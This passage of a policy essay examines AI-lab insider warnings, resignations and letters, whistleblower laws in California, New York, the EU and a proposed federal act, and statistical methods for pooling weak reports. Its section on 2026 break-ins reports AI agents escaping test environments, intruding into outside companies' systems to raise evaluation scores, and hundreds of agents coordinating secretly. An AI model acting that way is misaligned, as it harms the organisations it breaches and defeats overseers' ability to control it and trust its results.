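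These sources described something the public couldn't see, before any release, but they offered no measurements, and some of the sources may not work at either company. Neither company disputed in its published reply that its internal models were more capable. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

The sources said recent breakthroughs had "shocked" researchers, so insiders may speak up about gradual progress only after a sudden jump. They may also have waited to say anything. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the commentator Andrew Curran wrote that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, as they saw models grow more persistent and capable. If his impression is right,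 about five months passed before the public heard from many of them.

### Products, contracts and advertisements

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, could create violent and sexualised pictures. He reported this internally, then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. AIWI found that Microsoft kept the product on the market but updated some of its safety features. Of the sixteen cases, this is the clearest example of a report leading to a specific repair, and anyone with the tool could reproduce the fault in minutes by typing in similar requests.

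Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that Altman had announced in October 2025. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026. The company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. She calls the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised, TechSpot reports. The public record doesn't show which account is right. Her objection concerned one planned product that the public already knew about, so the news added only that a senior executive had disagreed with it.

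Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 because it was introducing advertisements in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it would label the ads and that they would not influence answers. Hitzig expected the company to abandon those promises as it came to depend on the money, according to Tech Brew (2026). She objected to a single decision, but the danger she described was slow. She gave her warning when OpenAI had just made its promises publicly, so anyone can later compare its conduct with them.

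Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July 2026 after Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He had won the support of more than 250 employees for a petition and sent the company's leaders a 25-page alternative, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026). Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that these commitments aren't binding.

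AIWI's collection leans the same way. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22, six from insiders who gave their names and sixteen from anonymous disclosures to journalists. The named insiders include Jones and Kokotajlo, as well as people who reported on Facebook, Tesla and a censored search engine that Google was building for China. All six tried internal channels before going outside, and in each case the company changed something. These cases are weak evidence of how often whistleblowing succeeds, because AIWI worked from public sources and would have missed complaints that managers quietly suppressed. AIWI also did not ask the companies for their side.

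AIWI's overview summarises five of the anonymous cases. They concern a contract demand, a tool for tracing leaks, an internal policy document, a failure to report illegal images, and the shortened testing at OpenAI. But when AIWI compared all sixteen cases, it noticed a slow pattern across companies. OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams in under two years, and xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025.

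### The staff letter and Coxon's resignation

Some insiders offer little except a forecast that outsiders can't check. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to human-level AI a risky gamble in January 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril" but did not say exactly why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*.

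The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026 was a forecast by a much larger group. It had 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

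The letter suits a slow danger because it calls for a way to slow down before anyone knows when it will be needed. It accused no one of wrongdoing and revealed no secrets. Its new information was the number of employees willing to sign, about 94 times as many as signed the 2024 letter. But Anthropic's chief executive also signed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, so employees were unlikely to lose their jobs for signing. By contrast, six of the thirteen people behind the 2024 letter withheld their names. Many signatures given at little risk may show less conviction than a few given at greater risk, but they do show that the worry extended beyond a handful of dissidents.

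Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew more attention than any earlier one. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The post got more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. But Coxon said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried that, in the future, companies under pressure to race would cut corners or skip steps in oversight.

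Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him the next day. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Anthropic said on 10 September that it would keep testing aggressively for dangerous capabilities and was interested in working with the industry on the pace of releases.

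Congress responded more broadly than it had to earlier statements by AI staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Several leading Democrats and a smaller number of Republicans called for new rules. One Republican, Anna Paulina Luna, wanted a special session on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

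It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon. Lawmakers were also reacting to the summer's break-ins by AI agents, which Senator Josh Hawley asked OpenAI about that same week. California's governor signed a law on AI auditors the day after Coxon's post, but the legislature had already passed it. After the resignation, Amodei and Altman endorsed the idea of pacing AI research, though Amodei had already signed the July letter.

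### Who first disclosed the 2026 break-ins

In 2026 AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human direction, got out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. These were sudden events with specific dates and victims. Companies and a victim revealed them first, and there is no public sign that an employee did.

The best-known attack hit Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and announced this the next day. The agents had also entered at least one other company, Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI did not identify its agents until a week after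 the attack, so its staff could not have warned anyone while it was happening.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during faulty evaluations that went back to April. The disclosure came up to three months after the breaches, and the public record doesn't show whether any employee knew sooner. OpenAI itself also reported a series of later incidents.

Two outside institutes, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated secretly and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Employees helped from inside. Korbak, later one of the dismissed researchers, was on OpenAI's team for working with METR and says he pressed for METR to have more access. Coxon, then at Anthropic, said that METR's report shocked him, and he resigned less than two weeks later. In his case the warning came from an outside institute,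 and he made it famous.

When another company is the victim of a break-in, it has its own records and its own reasons to speak. But nobody outside an AI company notices when a safety test becomes shorter or a model writes down less of its reasoning. The public also had to wait for insiders to disclose the 2023 hack at OpenAI, because the known victim was OpenAI itself. This suggests that employee reports add most when no outsider has been harmed yet, as with slow dangers. However, no insider in the table's cases from before July 2026 warned that agents might escape from their test environments.

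### Do resignations carry evidence or opinion?

Critics say that public resignations show how someone feels but give the public nothing to check. Some sceptics add that AI companies gain from talk of danger because it makes their products seem all-powerful. Stanciuc points out that even Hubinger's figure of over 10% is a personal estimate. It isn't based on a measurement that others could repeat.

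Insiders reply that they can't say more. According to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*, the signatories of the 2024 letter argued that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns outside their companies. The cases partly support this, since the three OpenAI researchers could hardly have shown that new designs hide more reasoning without describing the designs.

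Confidentiality does not explain every vague warning, though. Coxon said he had seen no compromise of safety at Anthropic, so he was not holding back evidence of one. Insiders can also report that safety is eroding by citing facts that reveal nothing about the technology. Kokotajlo counted colleagues, the people who spoke about OpenAI's testing compared how long it lasted, and journalists could compare Leike's complaint with a public promise. An insider who can't share her evidence can at least say whether she has any. She can say "I have seen this happen but can't give details" or "I expect this to happen" without revealing secrets, and a regulator should give the two statements different weight.

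An opinion can also be informative because of who holds it. When Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence, he was describing work that he leads and admitting something unflattering to his employer. That statement deserves more weight than his probability estimate, which drew more attention.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a different defence in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He argues that objections and public exits have achieved a lot for little effort, partly because many people in the companies want to do the right thing and partly because companies fear losing staff and having trouble hiring. This kind of pressure doesn't need new evidence, and it does seem to have worked on OpenAI's exit agreements, which were a specific and embarrassing problem. None of the three reports of erosion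 led to a known reversal. Departures may even make that kind of decline harder to spot. When about 14 of OpenAI's 30 or so safety specialists left, the company lost nearly half of the people who could remember how it used to test its models.

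## Does the law protect a warning about slow change?

The signatories of the 2024 letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, and in most of the United States they still do. The country has no general whistleblower law for private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain that federal protection depends on the kind of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only reports of a broken law. An employee who has watched testing shrink for two years therefore has to point to a law that the decline broke, unless she works somewhere that also protects warnings about danger.

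### Three disclosures under five laws

Suppose three employees of a large AI company each want to take a concern to a government agency:

- The skipped evaluation: the company's safety framework promises a biological-weapons evaluation before every release, and the company releases a model without one.
- The shrinking test: the company cuts a cybersecurity test from 100 hours to 40, in ten cuts of six hours each. Its framework promises "appropriate" testing and sets no minimum.
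- The improving model: each new internal model breaks into test computers a little more often than the last, and over a year the success rate climbs from 5% to 60%. The company has promised extra safeguards at 70%, so it adds none and breaks no rule.

The table shows whether each law would protect the employee from retaliation, assuming the law applies where she works. Congress has not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

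| Law | Skipped evaluation | Shrinking test | Improving model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Yes | Only if the cuts break a law, for example by making a public statement false | No |
| California SB 53, in addition | Yes | Safety staff only, if they can link the cuts to a possible catastrophe | Safety staff only, if they can link the model to a possible catastrophe |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Yes | If she reasonably believes the cuts create a substantial and specific danger | On the same condition, which is harder to meet |
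| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | If she has grounds to suspect that the company no longer assesses risks as the AI Act requires | If she has grounds to suspect that the safeguards fall short of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Only if the company broke federal law or is ignoring a serious danger | If she reasonably believes the company is failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger | On the same condition, which is harder to meet |

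### California's two laws

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who tell a government agency or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the section leaves out contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models, and doesn't protect warnings about dangers that break no law.

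The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which the governor signed in September 2025, partly fills the second gap by making more conduct illegal. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about how it follows the framework. The company that skipped its evaluation has therefore broken the law, and any employee can report it under section 1102.5.

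SB 53 defines a large frontier developer by its annual revenue (over $500 million) and the computing power it used to train a model. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known example. Other companies have probably qualified since by training larger models, but companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so some staff may not know whether the law covers their employer.

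The shrinking test is harder to report. If the framework had required 100 hours of testing, the first cut would have violated it unless the company changed the framework, and the company would have had to publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Even then, it could argue that no single six-hour cut was material. But the company promised only "appropriate" testing, so a tester has to argue that 40 hours is inappropriate, which is a matter of judgement. As under securities law, she has a stronger case if the company publicly overstates its testing, because she can then report a misleading statement. However, SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

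So a company can reduce its legal risk by keeping its framework vague. Bullock and Arnold (2025) similarly argued in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that protecting warnings about danger only when a company had broken its own policies would discourage companies from adopting strong ones. SB 53 is less restrictive, because it also protects some warnings when nobody has broken a rule.

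That protection is narrow. It covers a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety only if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause over $1 billion of damage. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

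The improving model might qualify, since it is getting better at breaking into computers and might one day do so on its own. But if the fear is that criminals will direct it, the Institute for Law & AI reads the law as not covering the warning, however large the attack. The law also excludes harm that accumulates over many incidents, because the damage must come from a single one. A model that steals $200,000 from each of 10,000 businesses over several years does $2 billion of damage, but no single theft comes near the threshold.

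Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the threshold is too high and too hard to prove. An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, not proof of it. Even that is hard for the tester to meet, because she can show that her company has become less likely to notice a dangerous ability, but not that the model has one.

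This protection applies only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Courts could read this to include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. An engineer in another department who notices that human review has weakened may have no protection unless she can point to a broken law.

According to the San Francisco Public Press, early drafts used a much wider definition that covered any employee, contractor, board member or officer, and amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed it. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that companies had worried about insiders revealing proprietary information. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details of the late changes.

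The law's final text protects a covered employee who warns about a catastrophic risk before anyone has been hurt, although the newspaper also reported that the law mostly protects staff only after harm has occurred. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, but the law uses that term to define which employees it covers and which incidents companies must report, not to limit what covered employees can warn about.

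SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and what it has done. Each quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. The law sets no deadline for a decision, but after six monthly updates that promise further review, the tester would have six dated records of delay to show the attorney general.

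Anonymity may be hard to keep when the complaint is about a trend. If only eight people worked on the cybersecurity test, a report that lists all ten cuts with their dates points to one of those eight. The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify the author. It also found that employees need only good faith to use the channel but need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished her.

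The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every ten and a half minutes. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, because once the employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

### Where "substantial and specific danger" comes from

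New York protects employees who report a practice that they reasonably believe is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", whether or not it is illegal. This protection, in Labor Law 740, also covers former employees and many independent contractors, though they must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. When New York passed its frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, it relied on this existing protection instead of copying the whistleblower provisions of SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI points out that New York's standard can cover serious harm to one person. Illinois's general whistleblower law uses almost the same words and also covers dangers to employees.

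The phrase comes from the rules for federal employees, which Congress wrote in 1978 and strengthened in the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989. To illustrate the phrase, the Senate committee behind the 1978 law said the law would protect a nuclear engineer who said that a particular reactor's cooling system was inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency wasn't protecting the environment.

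The leading court case concerns staffing. Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told the *Washington Post* in 2003 that she did not have enough officers. Two officers often patrolled a parkway near Washington where the recommended number was four, and accidents there had increased. Her department dismissed her the following year.

The board that hears federal employees' appeals first treated her remarks as one side of a policy dispute on which reasonable people could differ. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, ruled that this was the wrong test for a warning about public safety. In 2010 the court ruled that the law protected her statements, and in 2011 the board ordered her reinstatement.

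In its 2010 decision the court set out three things to consider:

1. How likely the harm is. A danger that would arise only under speculative or improbable conditions does not count.
2. When the harm may occur. Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
3. How bad the harm would be.

Likelihood and timing help determine whether the danger is specific, and the severity of the harm helps determine whether it is substantial. This legal test does not require dozens of deaths, and Sayidali and colleagues rely on such cases when they argue that the federal standard suits AI better than California's. The 2008 ruling also helps with slow change. A company could argue that reasonable people disagree about how long a test should last, but the court did not accept such disagreement as a sufficient answer to a safety warning.

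### Can ten small cuts add up to a specific danger?

Courts have not decided how this standard applies to an AI company's safety tests, so any answer must be inferred from cases about federal employees. The Chambers test does not require a single event. An employee may describe the total effect of several changes, as Chambers did when she compared the number of officers on patrol with the recommended number. The tester could likewise compare 40 hours with 100.

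She would have more trouble showing that harm was likely. Chambers could point to accidents that had already happened on a particular road. A shorter test leads to harm only if the model has a dangerous ability, the test misses it, and someone then misuses it. A court could easily call this speculative.

Old test records could make her warning more specific. Suppose she checks the logs for the last ten models and finds that in six of them the most serious problem appeared after hour 40. She could then say that the current test would probably have missed those six problems. That is much closer to the engineer's complaint about the cooling system than to a general complaint about standards.

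The same logs show why the law protects an early warning less well than a later one. After the third cut, the test still lasts 82 hours. If only one of the ten problems had appeared later than that, the tester could say that one serious problem in ten would now be missed. A judge might well find that danger too remote for the warning to be protected. The legal standard gets easier to meet as the danger grows, so the employee's legal claim is weakest when her warning would be most useful.

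In the case of the improving model, the employee can document the trend precisely, but its consequences depend on what outsiders could do with the model and how well they defend themselves. The timing factor also works against her if she expects harm in two years. Her best evidence would be a concrete event, such as a model breaking into a computer it had no permission to enter, but that event would itself be an alarm.

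Congress later established that a federal employee's warning doesn't lose protection because someone had already disclosed the same information or because a long time had passed since the events. Both rules matter for a slow decline, which several people may report in turn and which may have begun years before anyone recognised it. The proposed law for AI companies contains neither rule, though a court might reach the same result without them.

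### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, clause by clause

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties, would forbid companies to retaliate against staff who report one of two things. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security failure that could let someone steal the most advanced AI technology. The other is an "AI violation", which has two parts:

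- any violation of federal law during the development, deployment or use of AI
- any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The first part leaves out state law. The skipped evaluation breaks SB 53, but unless it also breaks a federal law, the employee would have to show that the company had failed to respond to a danger. She could rely on state law instead in California, but in most other states the federal bill might be her only protection.

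Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger. Its text is a little narrower, because it defines an AI violation as a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. Someone who reports a danger the day after discovering it may have no failure to report yet. If the danger is slow, she has more time to see how the company responds, but it may already have responded with a meeting or a study, as people who received warnings at Boeing and NASA often did. She would then have to argue that this response was not appropriate, and the bill does not specify how courts should judge that.

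If the company had added monitoring as the improving model's success rate rose, the employee would have little to report under the bill, even if she thought the new monitoring was too weak. If the company had done nothing because the rate was still below its own threshold, she could argue that a 60% success rate was already a danger and that the company had ignored it.

The bill sets a lower threshold for reports of security weaknesses. The lapse only has to be one that "could potentially" let someone acquire the technology, and the bill doesn't require a substantial danger. If the ten cuts had been to the checks that protect a model from theft, the bill would probably protect the tester even at an early stage. For cuts to safety tests, she would have to wait until she could describe a substantial and specific danger.

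The bill protects information about conduct that an employee "reasonably believes" is a vulnerability or violation, so she could be wrong about the danger of a 40-hour test and keep her protection if she had sensible grounds. It also covers contractors, former employees and former contractors.

The bill protects her reports only if she makes them to federal officials, regulators and law enforcement agencies, members and committees of Congress, her supervisor, or people at the company whom she reasonably believes can investigate or act. It also protects testimony and help with official investigations. It doesn't cover reports to the press, the public, independent researchers or private auditors. Chambers spoke to a newspaper, which federal employees may generally do unless the information is classified or a law forbids its release. The bill would not protect an AI company employee who did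 the same, nor would it cover Coxon's post on X or Robinson's article.

Under the bill, an employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, using the procedure for airline whistleblowers. If the department issues no final decision within 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her own bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. She would have up to six years to sue, or three from when she knew or should have known the important facts, but never more than ten.

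The generous time limits for lawsuits could mislead an employee, because under the airline procedure she must first file a complaint with the Department of Labor, normally within 90 days of the retaliation. A dismissal has a clear date, but if her manager gradually gives her less important work, she may not recognise this as retaliation until the 90 days have passed.

Under the bill, a whistleblower who wins gets her job back with the seniority she would have had, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. An engineer who earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months would receive $900,000 plus interest, less an adjustment for anything she earned elsewhere. The bill doesn't mention equity, which may be worth more than her salary, but a court could count its loss as damage.

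Under the bill, no contract can waive these rights, and a company can't force an employee into arbitration before she seeks relief. Exit agreements like OpenAI's could not stop a former tester from going to a regulator. But the ban on waivers protects only the rights in the bill, so it would not release her from a promise never to criticise the company in public.

### What Congress has done with the proposals

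Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups wrote to that committee's chairman in support.

Grassley then tried two ways round the committee. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Chris Coons filed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence authorization bill, which Congress treats as a law it has to pass, though filing an amendment doesn't guarantee a vote on it. In late September he asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, which skips a roll call but fails if one senator objects. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described the bill as still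 pending on 5 November, so neither attempt had made the protections law by then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at the end of September that broader Senate negotiations had also stalled.

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft puts whistleblower protections in the same subtitle as its rules on transparency and outside audits. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) described the aim as turning the leading state laws, including those against retaliation, into national standards.

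The lawmakers who wrote the draft have since split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July and which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bills could be recombined for a vote in December.

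This package could also weaken existing protection. Trahan's office says the package would federalize the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Section 1102.5 might survive as a general employment law, but staff could no longer rely on it when reporting breaches of SB 53's duties if those duties disappeared. Whether staff gained or lost would depend on how strict the federal duties were and whether Congress adopted the broad danger standard or SB 53's catastrophe threshold.

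### The European Union's rules and reporting tool

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate those models and to assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. These duties continue after a model's release, so staff can treat a decline in testing, or safeguards that lag behind a model's growing abilities, as a possible breach.

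The directive's definitions suit slow change better than most American laws do. The directive protects reasonable suspicions about breaches that have happened or are very likely to happen. It also counts acts that defeat the purpose of a rule as breaches, even if they are not strictly unlawful. A company might shorten a test until it can hardly find anything and still claim to evaluate its models. An employee could answer that the evaluation no longer serves its purpose. European courts have not settled how far this argument applies to AI testing.

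Under the directive, a company must generally acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. An employee who then goes to an authority should get feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. If nobody takes appropriate action in that time, she can go public and keep her protection. She can do so at once if she has good reason to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger. The 2024 letter never defined when an internal process had failed, and the directive comes much closer to doing so. But a company could still meet its deadline by promising another review, and the employee would have to argue that this was not appropriate action.

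The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can write anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions through a secure inbox. The inbox is useful for gradual problems because a first message will rarely show the whole trend, and investigators may need to ask for older figures.

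Protection is less certain outside Europe. Anyone can use the AI Office's reporting tool, but member states implement the directive through their own employment laws. A researcher in San Francisco who reports a breach to the AI Office might therefore have to rely on American law if her employer dismisses her. The AI Act also focuses on models that companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

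### Should the law protect warnings about legal dangers?

Supporters of a broad standard argue that AI companies can do dangerous things before any legislature has made them illegal. An employee who has to identify a broken law must wait for lawmakers to foresee the problem. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw that OpenAI's agents could escape during testing and told the government, when it was unclear whether any law would have protected her.

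Other industries already have such standards. Federal law protects railway workers who report a hazardous safety condition in good faith, and the San Francisco Public Press found that the laws for aviation and motor vehicles, as well as California's law for healthcare, also cover hazards that break no rule. Railways have detailed safety rules and a long accident record to help a court decide what is hazardous, but nobody has comparable evidence about how many hours of cybersecurity testing are enough.

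Companies' main objection concerns trade secrets, as it did with the 2024 letter. Gandhi told the newspaper that if too many people qualified for protection, more might use it unfairly against companies. Bullock and Arnold propose a secure government hotline or office for AI disclosures, with fixed procedures for handling sensitive material. SB 53 already exempts employees' reports from public records requests and requires officials to consider trade secrets before they pass a report on.

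Those safeguards don't fully answer the objection to the federal bill, because the bill would also protect disclosures to any member of Congress. A member's office may have no secure way to store an AI company's test results, and the member could discuss them in public. Lawmakers could direct technical documents to one secure office and still protect plain-language warnings to Congress.

A broad standard may also invite vague complaints. An employee who expects to lose her job could send a regulator a vague warning about safety culture and later claim that she was dismissed in retaliation. Requiring a reasonable belief should exclude most empty claims, and Legal 500 notes that the bill, unlike the SEC's programme, offers no financial award. But a company would still have to pay lawyers to defend a justified dismissal, and the heavy burden of proof would make some employers reluctant to dismiss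 anyone who had complained.

A detailed report of how a model can break into computers, or how someone could steal it, would be useful to criminals and foreign governments. The bill protects only lawful acts, so it doesn't excuse the illegal release of classified information. But it does protect a report to any "regulatory or law enforcement agency", which could include a small office with no experience of keeping such information safe.

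The agencies that receive a warning also need the power to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The attorney general could sue over the skipped evaluation and seek a penalty of up to $1 million, but may have no grounds to sue over the improving model, even if the employee who has tracked it persuades the office that she is right.

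## How could many small reports be combined into an early warning?

Most employees see only part of a slow decline. Each part has an innocent explanation, and a regulator who heard about only one would be right to do little. Someone who collected many observations might find the innocent explanations harder to believe, depending on how independent the observations are and how many reports a well-run company would produce anyway.

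### What twenty weak reports are worth

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 1% chance that safety practice at a company is failing. An employee then reports a kind of concern that staff are 1.5 times as likely to raise if safety practice is failing as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the regulator multiplies her odds of 1 to 99 by 1.5, which raises her estimate only slightly, to about 1.5%.

Twenty independent reports, each only as convincing as the first, multiply the odds by 1.5 twenty times, or by about 3,325. The odds become 3,325 to 99, a chance of about 97%.

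If all twenty people are repeating one rumour, the regulator effectively has one report and should stay at 1.5%. Real workplaces lie somewhere between this case and twenty independent reports. If the reports come from four teams, and the members of each team have formed a shared opinion by talking to each other, she has about four independent reports and a chance of about 5%. The result also depends heavily on the ratio, which she has to estimate. If it is 1.2 instead of 1.5, twenty independent reports raise the chance to only 28%.

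The 97% figure also ignores everyone who did not report. Suppose 100 employees could have reported, and each had a 30% chance of doing so if safety was failing and a 20% chance if it was not. Each report is still 1.5 times as likely if safety is failing, but a company where safety was not failing would produce about 20 reports. Once the regulator counts the 80 silent employees, 20 reports lower the chance that safety is failing to less than 0.1%. She would need about 40 to reach 97%. The number of complaints therefore means little without knowing how many people could have complained.

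### Adding up a trend

Reports also arrive over time, and a slow rise can be hard to see from month to month. Quality engineers have a tool for this, the cumulative-sum rule, which the British statistician E. S. Page published in 1954:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of reports in month t, and k is an allowance set a little above the normal monthly number. S starts at zero. Each month the office adds to S the number of reports above the allowance, or subtracts the shortfall, and it raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit, h. S can't fall below zero, so a few quiet years don't offset a later rise.

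Staff at a hypothetical company normally send four reports a month, but the average then begins to rise by half a report each month. The office uses k = 5 and h = 6.

| Month | Average reports, x | Reports above the allowance, x − 5 | Running sum, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 (alarm) |

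The alarm comes in month 7. An office that waited for ten reports in a single month would act in month 12.

Real counts fluctuate, which narrows the gap between the two rules. If they vary randomly around these averages (following a Poisson distribution), the cumulative rule has about a 54% chance of raising the alarm by month 6, and the ten-report rule about 40%. At a company that stays at four reports a month, the cumulative rule would give a false alarm about once every nine years and the ten-report rule about once every ten. An office that watched ten such companies with the cumulative rule should expect roughly one false alarm a year.

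The rule works only if the office keeps k fixed. Suppose that every quarter it instead resets S to zero and sets k to one more than the previous quarter's average. If reports rose by half a report per month, S would reach only 1.5 by the end of each quarter. The alarm would never sound, however many reports arrived, because the office's own baseline would rise with them. The office does need to adjust for a company doubling its staff, but it should do so by counting reports per hundred employees, not by following the recent average.

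### How aviation collects small reports

American aviation has collected small reports on a large scale since 1976 through the confidential Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), whose reports the Boeing tip counts left out. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain (NASA, 2021). The crew told United, which had no system for passing the warning to other airlines.

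The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received nothing in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union told the agency that it could not be the one to receive the reports. NASA, which does not license or punish pilots, took over in April 1976, and the FAA supplied money and a promise of limited immunity. Pilots, controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can all report. Under the rules in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still find that a person who reported her own violation broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her certificate if:

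- she broke the rule by accident
- the case involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified
- the FAA had found no other violation by her in the previous five years
- she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day when she knew or should have known about it

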